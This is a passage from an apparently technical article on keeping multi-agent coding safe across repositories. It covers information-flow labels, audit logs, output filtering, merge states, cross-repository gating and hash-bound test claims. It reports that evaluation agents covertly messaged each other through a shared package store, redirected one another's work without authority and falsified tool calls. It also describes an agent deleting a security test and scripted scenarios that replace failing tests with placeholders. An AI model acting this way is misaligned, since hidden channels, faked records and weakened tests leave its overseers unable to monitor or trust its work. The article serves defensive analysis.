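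The labels are useful only if something other than the model enforces them. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), each private record has a label naming its owner and permitted recipients, and ordinary program code checks every outbound call. The check runs even if someone has persuaded the model that the disclosure is routine.

The main drawback is that labels spread. A language model mixes everything in its context, and nobody can yet say reliably which inputs affected a given output. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), the only safe assumption at present is that the output has the labels of all the inputs. In the example, the planner couldn't fix a spelling mistake in the public library after it had read the private summary. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes a partial remedy, in which the system stores untrusted results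 in variables and the planner handles them without reading their contents. This keeps untrusted text out of the planner's context, but the planner then can't reason about that text.

Nesting makes this easier in one respect, because each subagent can have its own label. *APPA* (2026) keeps separate labels for each agent's run and shares one event log across the whole tree. A subagent that has never seen the private log could then work on the public library.

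Another approach is to have a model judge the whole run. Hong and colleagues trained one model to compress a run into a short internal representation and another to read that together with the full record. Their method had the best accuracy with all four underlying models on three benchmarks. On one of them, ASSEBench, it still missed 11% to 15% of unsafe runs. It judges a run after it has finished, so any leak has already happened.

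None of this would have caught the session-handling fault, because no private data went anywhere it shouldn't and the instructions came from the company's own user and planner. A label, like a narrower token, can't stop an edit that weakens revocation.

### Influence outside the delegation tree

The planner started A, B and C, so a diagram of who delegated to whom has three lines, all from the planner. But A also influenced B and C without a handoff, because they happened to look at repositories it had changed. B upgraded to the version of the library that A had changed, and C removed the revocation service because A had deleted the last call to it.

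A much larger case comes from the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do and how they behave, examined agents that OpenAI was running in an evaluation. Each agent had its own task and should have worked in isolation, but about 1,200 of them communicated through a package store they all used to install software. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this unsanctioned message board.

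The agents also gave each other work. One of them sent hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often passed parts of these on. When METR sampled 30 agents at random, 9 had received assignments that originated with that agent. The agent wasn't their parent, and OpenAI hadn't given it any authority over them. Tracing one of the nine through the delegation tree would have led from its actions to its original task and missed the agent that had redirected it.

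Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the agents had actually influenced one another. Using 1.2 million message board entries and about 1,300 agent transcripts, most of them extremely long, they traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the team reconstructed approximate times and compared them with exact times for 20 tool calls. The investigation used roughly $400,000 in computing credits.

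Even then the record had gaps. METR estimates it had records of a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, and some messages had gone through other channels. Agents had falsified tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts, though every case METR found was a small test. METR also had to delegate most of the reading to other AI agents, and sometimes took a while to notice their mistakes.

This was an unusual evaluation with a huge number of agents, many with impossible tasks, so it can't show how often ordinary coding agents influence each other this way. But the channel was a shared package store, which many companies have and few would include in a diagram of which agents can talk to each other.

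### Recording, restricting and filtering

People asked to approve each tool call soon stop checking what they approve. Wu, Chen and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Other safeguards operate where the agent's tools connect to outside systems. GitHub's agentic workflows, which run coding agents inside the company's automation service, combine three of these safeguards.

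The first is to record what passes through that layer. According to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), a firewall logs network destinations, a proxy logs requests to the language model, and a gateway logs tool calls. These components run outside the agent's container, so their logs should be harder for the agent to falsify than records it can reach from inside.

However, an accurate log can still explain little. Shi and DiFranzo note that a tool history may record a sent message but not which user request authorised its recipient. In METR's case, a firewall log might have shown only that the agents were contacting an approved package store, which they had to do to install software. Detailed logs also collect private records, credentials and employees' activity, so the company has to decide who may read them and for how long. They are bulky too, and the raw trace for the script that read the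 credentials took up 165 KB.

Caper, built by Wu, Chen and colleagues, uses such a trace to check each command while its effects can still be undone. It runs the command in a container, reduces the trace to a report of at most 8 KB, and asks a language model whether the effects fit the user's task. If the answer is no, it restores the snapshot. On a benchmark with harmful behaviour hidden inside ordinary tools, 7.8% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm, compared with at least 35.3% under six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1% of the matching harmless tasks. These results come from one run per task. Caper also switches off outbound network access because it can't roll back anything sent out, so tasks that need a live outside service can't run normally.

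The second reply limits what an agent can export. In GitHub's design, the agent can read from GitHub but can't write to it directly. Instead, it places proposed changes in a buffer. After the agent exits, separate programs filter out types of operation that the workflow's author hasn't allowed, limit the number of changes, and remove secrets and unwanted links from the content. A separate job with its own permissions then applies what is left. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft, describes this as a strict separation between the agent's read-only environment and the one that holds the permissions.

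This would have prevented several of the side effects in the first table, such as A pushing straight to a shared branch. But it makes the agent somewhat less useful. The agent can't open a pull request, see how the project's checks respond and correct its work within the same run, because nothing leaves the buffer until it exits. It also needs compilers, scripts and other tools from the host machine, and GitHub describes the balance between security and utility here as a fundamental trade-off. Reading other repositories requires a personal access token that covers them, so work across several repositories needs wider credentials from the start. The limits mostly concern the kind and number of changes. GitHub's example of a cap is three pull requests per run, which would have allowed the three that the planner needed to break session revocation.

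The third reply filters what an agent can read. GitHub Next assigns each item an integrity level based on its author and on whether a maintainer (someone who runs the project) has endorsed it:

| Level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| Merged | Merged pull requests, and commits on the default branch |
| Approved | Content from owners, members and collaborators, and everything in private repositories |
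| Unapproved | Content from other contributors, including first-time ones |
| None | Content from anonymous users and newcomers with no history |
| Blocked | Content from users the project has blocked |

The workflow's author sets a minimum level, and the system removes anything below it before the agent sees it. A refactoring agent might read only merged code. An agent that sorts bug reports needs a lower minimum, because many useful reports come from outsiders. A high minimum therefore protects the agent partly by hiding information it may need. Maintainers can promote an item with a label or a thumbs-up, but somebody has to read it first.

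The filter also approves comments based on their author, not their content. If an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, comments from that account still count as approved. For now, the system tracks secrecy labels without enforcing them, so it wouldn't stop the leak from the private log to the public library.

It would also do little to stop agents inside one company from misleading each other. Everything in a private repository has at least the "approved" integrity level, and GitHub's built-in list of trusted bots includes its own coding agent, Copilot. Once the company merges A's change to the library, the code without a revocation check has the highest integrity level, and B and C can read it under any setting.

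## Why every repository can pass while the combined change fails

When the company in the session-handling example merges agent A's change to the library, the service and deployment repositories don't change. Git can't update all three at once. A commit is atomic, so it takes effect completely or not at all, but it covers a single repository. A push with the atomic option from Git's *push.c* patch updates every branch it names or none, but only on one remote repository. So the company has to merge three times, and between merges, production can run a mixture of old and new code that nobody has tested.

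### The eight combined states

With *N* linked changes, each either merged or not, there are 2ᴺ combined states, so the example has eight. The outcome in each state depends on two details. First, the service is pinned to a library version, meaning its build file names the exact version to use, and B's upgrade changes that number. Second, the old library rejects every token if the revocation service doesn't respond. The table also assumes the company releases and deploys each change as soon as it merges.

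| Changes merged | What the service depends on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Old library, revocation service running | Safe |
| A | The same, because the service is still pinned to the old library | Safe |
| B | A library version that doesn't exist yet | Doesn't build |
| B and C | A library version that doesn't exist yet | Doesn't build |
| C | Old library, revocation service gone | Outage |
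| A and C | Old library, revocation service gone | Outage |
| A and B | New library, revocation service running but unused | Accepts revoked sessions |
| A, B and C | New library, revocation service gone | Accepts revoked sessions |

In both safe states the service still runs the old library, so customers don't get longer sessions. None of the eight states does what the user asked for, so merging carefully can't fix the problem.

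When B's change doesn't build, the previous version of the service stays in production. This is harmless if only B has merged, but if C has merged too, the previous version can't reach the revocation service and every customer gets an error. The two outages also depend on the old library rejecting tokens when the revocation service doesn't answer. If it accepted them, the outages would become two more states that accept revoked sessions, and probably nobody would notice.

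If the company merges one change at a time, production passes through only four of the eight states, and the merge order determines which four. Every order starts with no changes merged and ends with all three, so only the two states in between depend on the order. In general, merging *N* changes one at a time takes production through *N* + 1 states, so with ten linked changes it passes through 11 of the 1,024 possible states.

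| Merge order | After the first merge | After the second merge |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | Safe | Accepts revoked sessions |
| A, C, B | Safe | Outage |
| B, A, C | Doesn't build | Accepts revoked sessions |
| B, C, A | Doesn't build | Doesn't build |
| C, A, B | Outage | Outage |
| C, B, A | Outage | Doesn't build |

Five of the six merge orders cause a failure that somebody would notice and investigate. The exception is A, B, C, which is also the order a careful team would choose, because it releases the library before the service that needs it and removes the revocation service only when nothing calls it. Merging in this order therefore prevents every noticeable failure but leaves the security fault.

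Order matters again when the company rolls back the changes. After the laptop is stolen, an engineer might reasonably revert B's upgrade to bring back the library with the revocation check. That leaves A and C merged, which is one of the outage states. Restoring the deployment repository alone brings back a revocation service that nothing calls. The engineer has to restore the deployment first and then revert the upgrade, but neither repository records this order.

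### How often agents complete changes across repositories

Changes that span several repositories are common. *WideSWE* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.7 million pull requests in 103 groups of related repositories and found that 109,233 (about 6%) linked to another repository in the same group. That count includes passing references, so fewer than 6% were part of a joint change. Companies are also automating such changes. GitHub's *MultiRepoOps* guide describes AI-powered workflows that copy features from one repository to others.

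*WideSWE* is a benchmark built from these pull requests. Its 120 tasks, half bug fixes and half features, require changes to 253 target repositories. In 96 of the tasks, one repository supplies something that another uses, as the library does for the service. In the other 24, several repositories need the same behaviour but don't depend on each other. The agent gets one request and a workspace with the target repositories and up to 20 others, and has to work out which ones to edit. It solves a task only if every target repository passes hidden tests for both the new behaviour and existing behaviour that should still work.

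Wang and colleagues tried seven combinations of a model and an agent program. The worst solved 10.83% of the tasks. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, solved 42.50%, but it fully solved at least one target repository in 83.33% of the tasks. In 48 of its 69 failures, one repository passed all its tests of the new behaviour while another did not. A developer who looked only at the passing repository would have had good reason to approve the change.

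In about three fifths of those 69 failures, the agent edited every target repository but still got something wrong. In most of the rest, it missed a necessary change. One task required the same policy in the Go, Python and Ruby versions of a library from Sentry, an error-monitoring company. The agent decided that "the target is the Go SDK", read the Python code for reference, and changed only the Go code. The Go version passed all 14 of its new tests, but the Python and Ruby versions passed none of theirs.

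Another Sentry task shows why even complete coverage with passing tests may not be enough. One program had to send details of a Java exception (an error raised while a program runs) to another, called Symbolicator. The task required a structured record with a type and an optional module, but the agent made both programs use a plain string with the exception's name. The agent's own tests also used strings, so all 18 local tests in Symbolicator passed, but Symbolicator passed only one of the six hidden tests of the new behaviour. A test of whether the two programs could communicate would also have passed if the same agent had written it, because the agent had misread the request.

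Two repositories don't have to follow the same rule to work together. In a task about timeouts in gRPC, a system that programs use to call one another, the successful solution made the Java side send only positive values while the Go side kept accepting the zeros that older versions send. A reviewer who only checked whether the two diffs were consistent might have objected.

### One agent for all repositories or one for each

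The planner in the session-handling example gave each repository to a different agent. Wang and colleagues tested a similar split on 89 tasks, using their best configuration. In the joint setting, one run had access to the whole workspace. In the separate setting, each target repository had its own run, which received the full request but could not access the other repositories.

Joint runs solved 36 tasks and separate runs solved 32, including 12 that only the joint runs solved and 8 that only the separate runs solved. A split of 12 to 8 could easily be chance, and some tasks would probably change outcome if the same setting were repeated. The comparison therefore doesn't show that either arrangement is better overall, though the separate runs needed about three times as many requests to the model.

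Joint and separate runs seem to fail for different reasons. Of the 20 repositories that the joint run failed without editing, 12 succeeded with their own run. In the Sentry task with three languages, for example, separate runs completed all three. Of the 53 repositories that the joint run edited but got wrong, only 5 succeeded with their own run. A separate agent is good at remembering to edit its repository but apparently not much better at getting a hard change right.

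A separate run also lacks facts that are only in the other repository. In a task from Ansible, an automation tool, one program had to query another program's database. The joint run read the other program's code and used its actual table and column names. The separate run had no access to that code and queried a different table with a different column name.

Every separate run had the full request, so this experiment doesn't test what happens when a planner drops conditions from a brief. Agents A, B and C were hampered both by working separately and by having an incomplete request.

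### When neither side works alone

In some *WideSWE* tasks, each repository's change is useful by itself. In *CrossSWE*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from changes that work only when every repository's patch is applied. For each candidate task, they took the original developers' N patches and ran the tests of the new behaviour on all 2ᴺ combinations. They kept the task only if those tests passed with all the patches and failed with every incomplete set, including none.

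One of their examples is a real fault in session handling. When a session refreshed, oauth2-proxy, which handles sign-ins, merged several cookies into a single header, and authentication failed. To fix this, oauth2-proxy had to keep the cookies as a list, and Higress, the gateway that receives them, had to process and send each one separately; neither change was enough on its own.

*CrossSWE* has 171 tasks, 165 of them with two repositories. The best of five models, GPT-6.1 Sol, solved 58.48%. Chen and colleagues then split each two-repository task into two smaller ones, for a total of 330. The agent could still see both repositories but had to change only one, and the same model solved 64.55%. On the joint tasks, the main cause of 44.2% of GPT-6.1 Sol's failures was inconsistency between repositories, such as incompatible interfaces, including cases where the code didn't build. This was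 the largest category of failure for every model they reported.

If an agent had a 64.55% chance of getting each side right, and the two successes were independent, it would get both right about 42% of the time (0.6455²). The actual figure is 58.48%, which suggests that the successes are correlated. At these rates, an agent that gets one side right gets the other right about nine times in ten. This is only approximate, because the two rates come from separate runs and the joint figure includes six tasks with more than two repositories. But a correlation makes sense, since an agent that has understood an interface can usually implement both ends of it.

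*WideSWE* found a weaker correlation between repositories than *CrossSWE* did. On its two-repository tasks, the best configuration solved 63.08% of the repositories and 42.99% of the tasks, close to the 40% expected if the results were independent. An agent that had solved one repository solved the other 68% of the time, compared with 63% for any repository. This is probably because *CrossSWE* supplies only the repositories that need changes and specifies the behaviour required across them, while *WideSWE* leaves the agent to find the scope. An agent that overlooks one repository may still solve the other, which weakens the correlation. The models and tasks also differ, so this explanation is a guess. If it's right, a pass in one repository is decent evidence about the other when the agent knows both need changes, but poor evidence when it may not know.

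Both benchmarks measure whether software does what was requested, not whether it is safe. Twenty-one of the *CrossSWE* tasks concern security, identity or monitoring, but they too are judged by tests of what the software should do. The closest thing to a safety measure is the set of regression tests in *WideSWE*. The best configuration broke some tested behaviour in 9% of the repositories that had these tests. The evaluators supply the tests, so an agent gains nothing by deleting one, the way A deleted the revocation test. The tests can cover only behaviour that somebody had already tested and that the original developers' solution kept.

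### Testing changes together before they merge

The obvious remedy is to test the combined change before merging it, which a merge queue does for one repository. According to GitHub's *Managing a merge queue*, the queue takes the latest version of the target branch, adds the pull requests already waiting and then the new one, and runs the required checks on the result. The new pull request merges only if those checks pass. This catches changes that pass individually but conflict with each other, and authors don't have to keep updating their branches.

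A merge queue wouldn't help with the session-handling change, because each of the three repositories has its own queue. Each queue would test one of the agents' pull requests against its own repository's branch. A's and C's would pass straight away, and B's would pass once the company had released A's version of the library.

Zuul, an open-source gating system, extends the idea across repositories. Zuul's *Project Gating* describes how it tests many changes at once by assuming that they will all succeed. Suppose reviewers approve five changes in quick succession:

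1. Zuul starts five jobs in parallel. The first tests change 1, the second tests changes 1 and 2 together, and so on up to the fifth, which tests all five.
2. If every job passes, Zuul merges all five changes, and each has been tested on exactly the code it joins.
3. If change 3 fails, Zuul merges 1 and 2, removes 3, and tests 4 and 5 again without it.

In Zuul, several repositories can share one queue, and each job then includes the changes ahead of it from all of them. A developer can also make a pull request depend on a change in another repository by adding a "Depends-On" line with that change's address. Zuul puts the other change first, and if it fails, neither can merge. For each change in the queue, Zuul freezes the versions of all the repositories involved, so a job that starts an hour late still tests the same combined state.

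Speculation wastes work when changes fail. Each failure makes Zuul restart the tests for every change behind it, so in the worst case it tests changes one at a time. If ten changes each have a 95% chance of passing, all ten pass on the first attempt only 60% of the time. Uber's SubmitQueue also tests speculatively, and it stops running builds when newer changes look more likely to succeed. *CI at Scale* (2025) estimates that this affected 40% to 65% of builds in the company's main repositories. Agents that open more pull requests, or worse ones, would add to the wasted work.

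### The session-handling change in a gate

Suppose the three repositories share a Zuul queue. B's upgrade lists A's library change as a dependency, and C's removal of the revocation service lists B's upgrade as a dependency. Zuul orders the changes A, B, C and tests three combined states.

| Job | Changes included | What the tests check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library | A | A token lasts 24 hours and then expires | Pass |
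| Service | A and B | Requests with valid tokens succeed | Pass |
| Deployment | A, B and C | The configuration is well formed and lists every program it needs | Pass |

The gate blocks all four states that fail to build or would cause an outage. It then merges all three changes, and the resulting service accepts revoked sessions. This time the company did test the combined state that it deployed, but no test checked whether the service rejects revoked sessions.

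Even the service job can test the wrong library version. According to Zuul's *Cross Project Gating*, Python projects normally download the packages they need from an external source, so the job needs a special step to install the version waiting in the queue. If the team forgets this step, B's job fails because the library version it requires isn't public yet. Forgetting the step would be worse if B had a looser version requirement, because the job would then install the old library from the public source and pass, having tested a combination that nobody is about to deploy.

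Now suppose the team adds the missing test to the service job. The test signs a user in, revokes the session and tries to use it again. It fails when A's and B's changes are combined, so Zuul removes B's change from the queue, along with C's, which depends on it. A's change still merges because its own job passed. Production is safe for now because the service remains pinned to the old library. But the company has published a library without a revocation check, and the next agent to upgrade to it may be working on a service with no such test.

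To stop A as well, the library job would have to build the service with the new library and run the revocation test on that build. Zuul can do this because a job can use several repositories. But someone has to think of it and keep the test where A can't delete it. No one is clearly responsible for the revocation test, just as no one was clearly responsible for the condition that the planner left out of its briefs.

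### What a gate can't see

A gate can account for a dependency only if somebody has declared it or put the repositories in a shared queue. B would probably declare its dependency on the library, because it changed the version number. C might not declare anything, because it found no callers, concluded that the revocation service was unused, and had no reason to ask which change had made it unused.

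A shared queue makes up for some missing declarations, since each job includes the changes ahead of it. But without declarations, the order depends on when reviewers approve the changes. If they approve C's change first, Zuul tests the removal of the revocation service against the old service and library. Zuul would catch the outage only if one of the jobs signs a customer in.

Sometimes the repositories have no dependency to declare. The Go, Python and Ruby libraries in the Sentry task don't use each other, so the Go change can pass on its own in any queue. But the Python and Ruby changes are missing, and a gate can't detect a pull request that nobody has opened.

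Repositories with different owners are harder still. Zuul can follow a dependency across hosting systems, such as from a change in Gerrit, a code review system, to a GitHub pull request. But if the two repositories don't share a queue, the change that the other depends on has to merge before the dependent change can enter its queue. A company also can't make the maintainers of an outside library merge a change or add the company's tests to their own.

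stanhu, fabiopitino and shekharpatnaik (2025), in *Poly Repos*, run into ownership even within one organisation. They propose "change sets" for GitLab, whose merge requests (its name for pull requests) each cover a single project. A change set would group merge requests from several projects so that people can review, merge and revert them together. The proposal leaves open who should have permission to merge a set. One suggestion is to allow it only for users who can merge in every project involved. Another is to use a service account, though the pipelines that run after the merge would then run under that account's identity. An agent that merges change sets would need one of these, and either would give it more authority than any of the three agents in the example had.

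Even after a perfect joint test, the system merges into one repository after another, and the second merge can fail. Gerrit has a setting that submits all changes with the same topic (a shared label) together. Gerrit's *cross repository changes* guide recommends it because submitting them separately can break the build for other developers. But Zuul's *Queue* documentation says that submitting them together isn't atomic either.

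The risk is greatest when two changes depend on each other, so that neither can safely merge first. Zuul allows such cycles only if an administrator enables them, and its documentation calls them an antipattern. It tests the whole cycle together and merges the changes only after every part passes. If one merge then fails after another has succeeded, the branches may be broken and a person has to repair them. *Circular Dependencies*, an early Zuul design document, explains why the repair isn't automatic. Zuul would have to revert a change or overwrite a branch, and the network problem that stopped the merge could also block the repair. The first version of GitLab's change sets would likewise merge on a "best effort" basis, without guaranteeing that either all the changes merge or none do.

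### Changes that are safe at every step

Teams don't need a simultaneous merge if they release compatible changes in stages. They add the new behaviour alongside the old, move everything that uses the old behaviour to the new, and only then remove the old. Developers often call this "expand and contract".

Many changes that look inseparable can work this way. A *CrossSWE* task needs all its patches before the new behaviour works, but a partly patched system may still do everything it did before. In that case, merging in two steps does no harm, and the feature starts working after the second step. In the gRPC solution, either side could apparently have been released first, because one became stricter about what it sends and the other stayed tolerant about what it accepts.

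The simplest safe version of the session-handling change would extend the token's life and leave the revocation check in the library. If the company really wants callers to do the check, it could proceed like this:

1. The service adds its own revocation check while still pinned to the old library, so for a while both of them check.
2. The library releases a version with 24-hour tokens and no check.
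3. The service upgrades to that version.

The revocation service stays because the service now calls it. Revoked sessions stop working at every stage of this path, and the company can pause after any step. This is useful with agents, which sometimes stop halfway. In one *WideSWE* task, Gemini 3.8 Flash made 562 requests, finished one repository, and began investigating the second, but never changed it. A staged change would have left the feature unfinished without causing an outage.

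This requires more merges and more waiting, and somebody has to enforce the order. If the service upgrades before it has its own check, the fault returns.

The removal stage is also less safe than it looks. Before a team removes something old, it usually tests whether anybody still uses it, perhaps by counting calls for a few weeks. After A and B's original changes, the revocation service would have received no calls, so C's removal would have passed. But that test is only sound if callers stopped because they had moved to something better, and these callers had lost their revocation check.

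### Moving everything into one repository

If the library, service and deployment configuration were in a single repository, one commit could change all three. A reviewer would see in one diff that the library no longer checks for revocation, that nothing else does, and that the revocation service is going away. Of the replies so far, this comes closest to making the fault visible to someone who isn't already looking for it.

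That benefit depends on the change arriving as one pull request. If the planner still starts three agents and each opens its own pull request, the intermediate states occur again within one repository instead of across three.

Using a single repository can also remove the safe state in which only A's change has merged. Code in a single repository often uses the current version of everything else instead of pinned versions, so the service picks up A's change as soon as it merges, and B's upgrade is unnecessary. But the service's tests also run against the new library immediately, while A's decision is fresh and easy to undo. This is a clear improvement if one of those tests revokes a session; otherwise, the fault reaches customers one merge sooner.

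Even an atomic commit can cause the outage from the table for a few minutes, because companies usually replace running programs gradually, a few servers at a time. If the revocation service shuts down before the last old copy of the session service does, that copy rejects every customer it handles.

The biggest drawback of a monorepo is broader read access. Plumb (2026), in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*, points out that GitHub's permissions apply to a whole repository, so read access can't be set separately for each directory. Required-reviewer rules can limit who merges changes to a directory, but they don't hide its contents. No token could limit agent A to seeing only the library, and any subagent that could read one file could read them all.

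Plumb was writing about an intrusion at OpenAI in July 2026. Researchers at Hacktron, a security startup, started from a bug in OpenAI's community forum and reached its internal monorepo in under 72 hours. They took over an employee's account that was connected to Codex and used it to open one harmless pull request. They didn't read the source code, so the case shows how far one compromised account could reach but not what an attacker would have found. Erik Avakian, a security adviser whom Plumb interviewed, advises against keeping code with different security needs in one repository. For session handling, that might mean putting the library that issues tokens in a separate repository from the services that use it, which brings back the problem of combined states.

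## Binding test results and approvals to the code they depend on

A test result describes the code that ran, and an approval covers the code that the reviewer saw. If other agents change that code before the merge, both records remain but are out of date. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives a small example. One agent adds a cache for prices and makes the existing update function clear it. Another agent, starting from the same code, adds a bulk update that writes straight to the database. Each change works alone and Git merges them without a conflict, but the merged program keeps quoting a price of 100 after a bulk update changes it to 80.

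This kind of conflict is easy to produce on purpose. When Xia and colleagues had one patch change a function that an agent needed for its own task, the combined code failed in 97% of runs. On 417 pairs of real changes to Django, a Python web framework, only one of 834 runs failed this way, perhaps because review had already made the pairs compatible. Neither figure measures how often these conflicts occur in unreviewed parallel work.

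According to GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023), an approval goes stale if the merge base (the closest commit that the branch and its target have in common) changes after the review. If the team has turned on the dismissal of stale approvals, somebody has to approve again, though GitHub keeps most approvals when the new merge base introduces no new changes. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* recommends the same setting for new commits, because a developer could otherwise get an approval and then push different code. These rules cover only the pull request's own commits and merge base, so an approval can stay in place when somebody changes code elsewhere that the reviewed lines depend on.

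### Three choices of what to bind

A claim here is a statement such as "the tests for the session code pass", stored with a record of who checked it and how. Binding a claim to code means storing a hash of that code with the claim. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes whenever the content does, so a program can check whether the claim still applies by recomputing the hash and comparing it with the stored one. Deciding which code to hash is the difficult part.

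- **The edited module alone.** (A module here is a directory of source files.) This is cheap, but the claim survives a change to some other module that the code relies on.
- **The whole repository.** No change inside the repository can slip past, but every edit expires every claim. Requiring each branch to be up to date before it merges works roughly like this, and GitHub says it forces developers to update a branch several times and wait for the checks after each update.
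- **The module and everything it depends on.** This expires only the claims that a change could affect, provided somebody knows all the dependencies.

Tiwari, Vass and Singh (2026), in *Assay*, describe a tool that takes the last approach.

### How Assay decides that a claim has expired

Assay works in four steps:

1. It hashes every file, and then hashes each module's list of file names and file hashes. The result is the module's content hash, *h*(*m*).
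2. It reads the import statements to find out which modules use which others. A module's dependency cone is the module itself plus every module it can reach by following imports.
3. It computes a cone hash for each module, starting with the modules that import nothing. If *m* imports *d*₁ to *d*ₖ, its cone hash is *c*(*m*) = *H*(*h*(*m*), *c*(*d*₁), …, *c*(*d*ₖ)), where *H* is the hash function.
4. When somebody records a claim, Assay stores the current cone hash of each module the claim is about. The claim is fresh as long as all of these hashes still match, and stale otherwise.

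The formula would be circular for modules that import each other, so Assay treats each such group as one unit with a shared cone hash.

Suppose the service repository has four modules. The "api" module imports "session", both "session" and "reports" import "store", and "store" imports nothing.

| Module | Cone hash |
|---|---|
| store | *H*(*h*(store)) |
| session | *H*(*h*(session), *c*(store)) |
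| reports | *H*(*h*(reports), *c*(store)) |
| api | *H*(*h*(api), *c*(session)) |

Each module has a claim that its tests pass. If an agent edits "session", its content hash and cone hash both change. The cone hash for "api" also changes, because the cone hash for "session" is one of its inputs. The hashes for "store" and "reports" don't depend on "session", so their claims stay fresh. The next table compares the three bindings for an edit to each module.

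| Edited module | Claims that need rechecking | Missed by module-only binding | Rechecked needlessly by whole-repository binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| store | All four | session, reports, api | None |
| session | session, api | api | store, reports |
| reports | reports | None | store, session, api |
| api | api | None | store, session, reports |

The four edits require eight rechecks. Cone binding triggers exactly those eight, module-only binding four of them, and whole-repository binding sixteen.

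Tiwari and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Cone binding is sound, meaning that a claim always expires if anything in its cone changes. The changed module gets a new content hash and hence a new cone hash, which feeds into the cone hash of every module that imports it, and so on up to the module the claim is about. Adding or removing an import can't avoid this, because somebody has to edit a file in the cone to do it. Cone binding is also minimal, meaning that a claim never expires unless something in its cone has changed. If nothing has, all the inputs to the hash are the same, so the hash is too. (Both proofs ignore the tiny chance that two different contents have the same hash.)

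Expiry is minimal only at the level of whole modules, though. Correcting a comment in "store" expires all four claims, even though it can't change any test result. *EA-Graph* (Hsu, Chi and Everett, 2026) reports that in its generated test repositories, tracking changes by file flagged about 88 of 96 program behaviours as suspect when only about 17 were affected. This happened largely because many behaviours read different entries of the same table.

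The soundness proof requires a complete dependency graph, which is hard to get in practice. Assay uses a proper parser for Python but text patterns for the other languages it supports. Its import graph also misses code that a program generates or loads dynamically. Code also depends on more than its imports. According to *Assurance Envelopes for Autonomous Coding Agents* (2026), a change to the compiler, the runtime or the assumptions behind a piece of evidence can invalidate that evidence.

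Tests are another gap because the code they check doesn't import them. If the tests are in their own directory, they are outside that code's dependency cone, so an agent could weaken a test without causing any claim about the code to expire.

### How many claims a change expires

Tiwari and colleagues gave every module in five public repositories one claim, drew 100 random sets of edited modules, and counted the claims each binding would recheck. These are the results for sets of four modules, where whole-repository binding always rechecks 100% of claims.

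| Repository | Modules | Rechecked with cone binding | Rechecked with module-only binding | Required rechecks missed by module-only binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Express | 35 | 16.6% | 11.4% | 27.8% |
| Flask | 16 | 66.7% | 25.0% | 45.7% |
| Gin | 7 | 81.9% | 57.1% | 29.3% |
| Axum | 90 | 66.3% | 4.4% | 67.6% |
| FastAPI | 195 | 7.9% | 2.1% | 22.7% |

The saving depends on the structure of the repository. FastAPI contains many small examples that depend on one central package, so most random edits affect almost nothing else. Axum's modules form long dependency chains, and two thirds of its claims expire. Gin has only seven modules, so editing four of them changes most of the repository anyway.

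The last column probably averages the share of required rechecks missed in each trial, which makes module-only binding look better than it is. In Axum, module-only binding rechecked 4.4% of claims when 66.3% needed rechecking, so it missed about 93% of the required rechecks across all trials. The same calculation gives 73% for FastAPI.

Real edits aren't spread randomly across modules either. FastAPI's central package had 38 commits in the 90 days before the measurement, the most of any module, and a change to it reaches 177 of the 195 modules. A random set of four modules includes that package only about 2% of the time. The 7.9% figure is therefore probably far too low for an ordinary week's work on FastAPI.

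This experiment compared hashes and ran no tests, so a missed recheck in the table isn't necessarily a missed fault. For *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, Alenezi (2026) constructed 441 review comments on small Python programs and ran tests as each program went through edits that repaired the fault, half repaired it, or brought it back. His procedure, REVAL, records which functions and settings a check uses while it runs, and repeats the check only when one of them changes. In all 6,420 comparisons, REVAL gave the same result as repeating every check after every edit, and it ran 34% fewer tests. A version that tracked functions but not settings missed every case in which a changed setting had brought the fault back.

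REVAL was 3.3 times slower overall because the tests took microseconds and the bookkeeping took longer. Alenezi estimates that it would save time if a single test run took more than about 0.42 milliseconds, which is very short for a real test.

Rechecking helps only if the check can detect the fault. When REVAL's only test was the reviewer's example, it declared the fault fixed in 37% of the cases where the fault remained. With five tests, this fell to under 3%. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) reports the same weakness in long runs where a main agent and its subagents rebuilt existing programs. In 30 intervals, at least five hidden tests that had been passing began to fail and kept failing. In 29 of these, an agent later compared the program with the original, and in 11 a broad comparison reported no difference. The evidence in those 11 intervals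 was fresh, but it didn't cover the behaviour that had broken.

### A merge gate without a model

Assay's merge gate follows fixed rules and does not rely on a language model's judgment. It sets the required evidence based on how many modules a change can reach, how often those modules change and how many others import them. A small change needs passing tests for the edited modules. A wider one needs passing tests for every module it can reach, and the riskiest changes also need code-style checks, a scan for leaked secrets and a person's approval. Somebody other than the author must accept each claim. A program signs each record with a secret key, which the agent must not be able to read.

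Tiwari and colleagues tested the gate with 12 scripted scenarios on a twelve-file Python project. The gate passed the three honest scenarios, one of them after a person settled a dispute. It blocked the other nine, which included tests run before the edit, tests that covered the edited module but not the modules that depend on it, an agent approving its own claim, and forged records.

In one scenario, a script broke the code, replaced the failing test with a placeholder, and got a careless reviewer to accept the result. The gate blocked the change because fewer tests had run than before, and it allows a drop only with a person's approval. This rule could have stopped agent A's change, which removed the revocation check and its test, even though nobody at the company was thinking about revocation. But the gate only counts tests, so if A had also added a new test for the 24-hour lifetime, the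 total would have stayed the same and the gate would have passed the change. Tiwari and colleagues plan to track individual tests, which would close this gap.

Twelve correct results are weak evidence of how the gate would perform in practice. The same people wrote the checks and the tricks, and scripts played both the agent and the reviewer, so nothing in the experiment tried to find a way around the rules. Tiwari and colleagues recommend independent attacks for this reason. They haven't yet measured whether agents do better work with Assay. The gate also doesn't check whether the tests suffice, so a weak set of tests passes as long as it is fresh, signed and no smaller than before.

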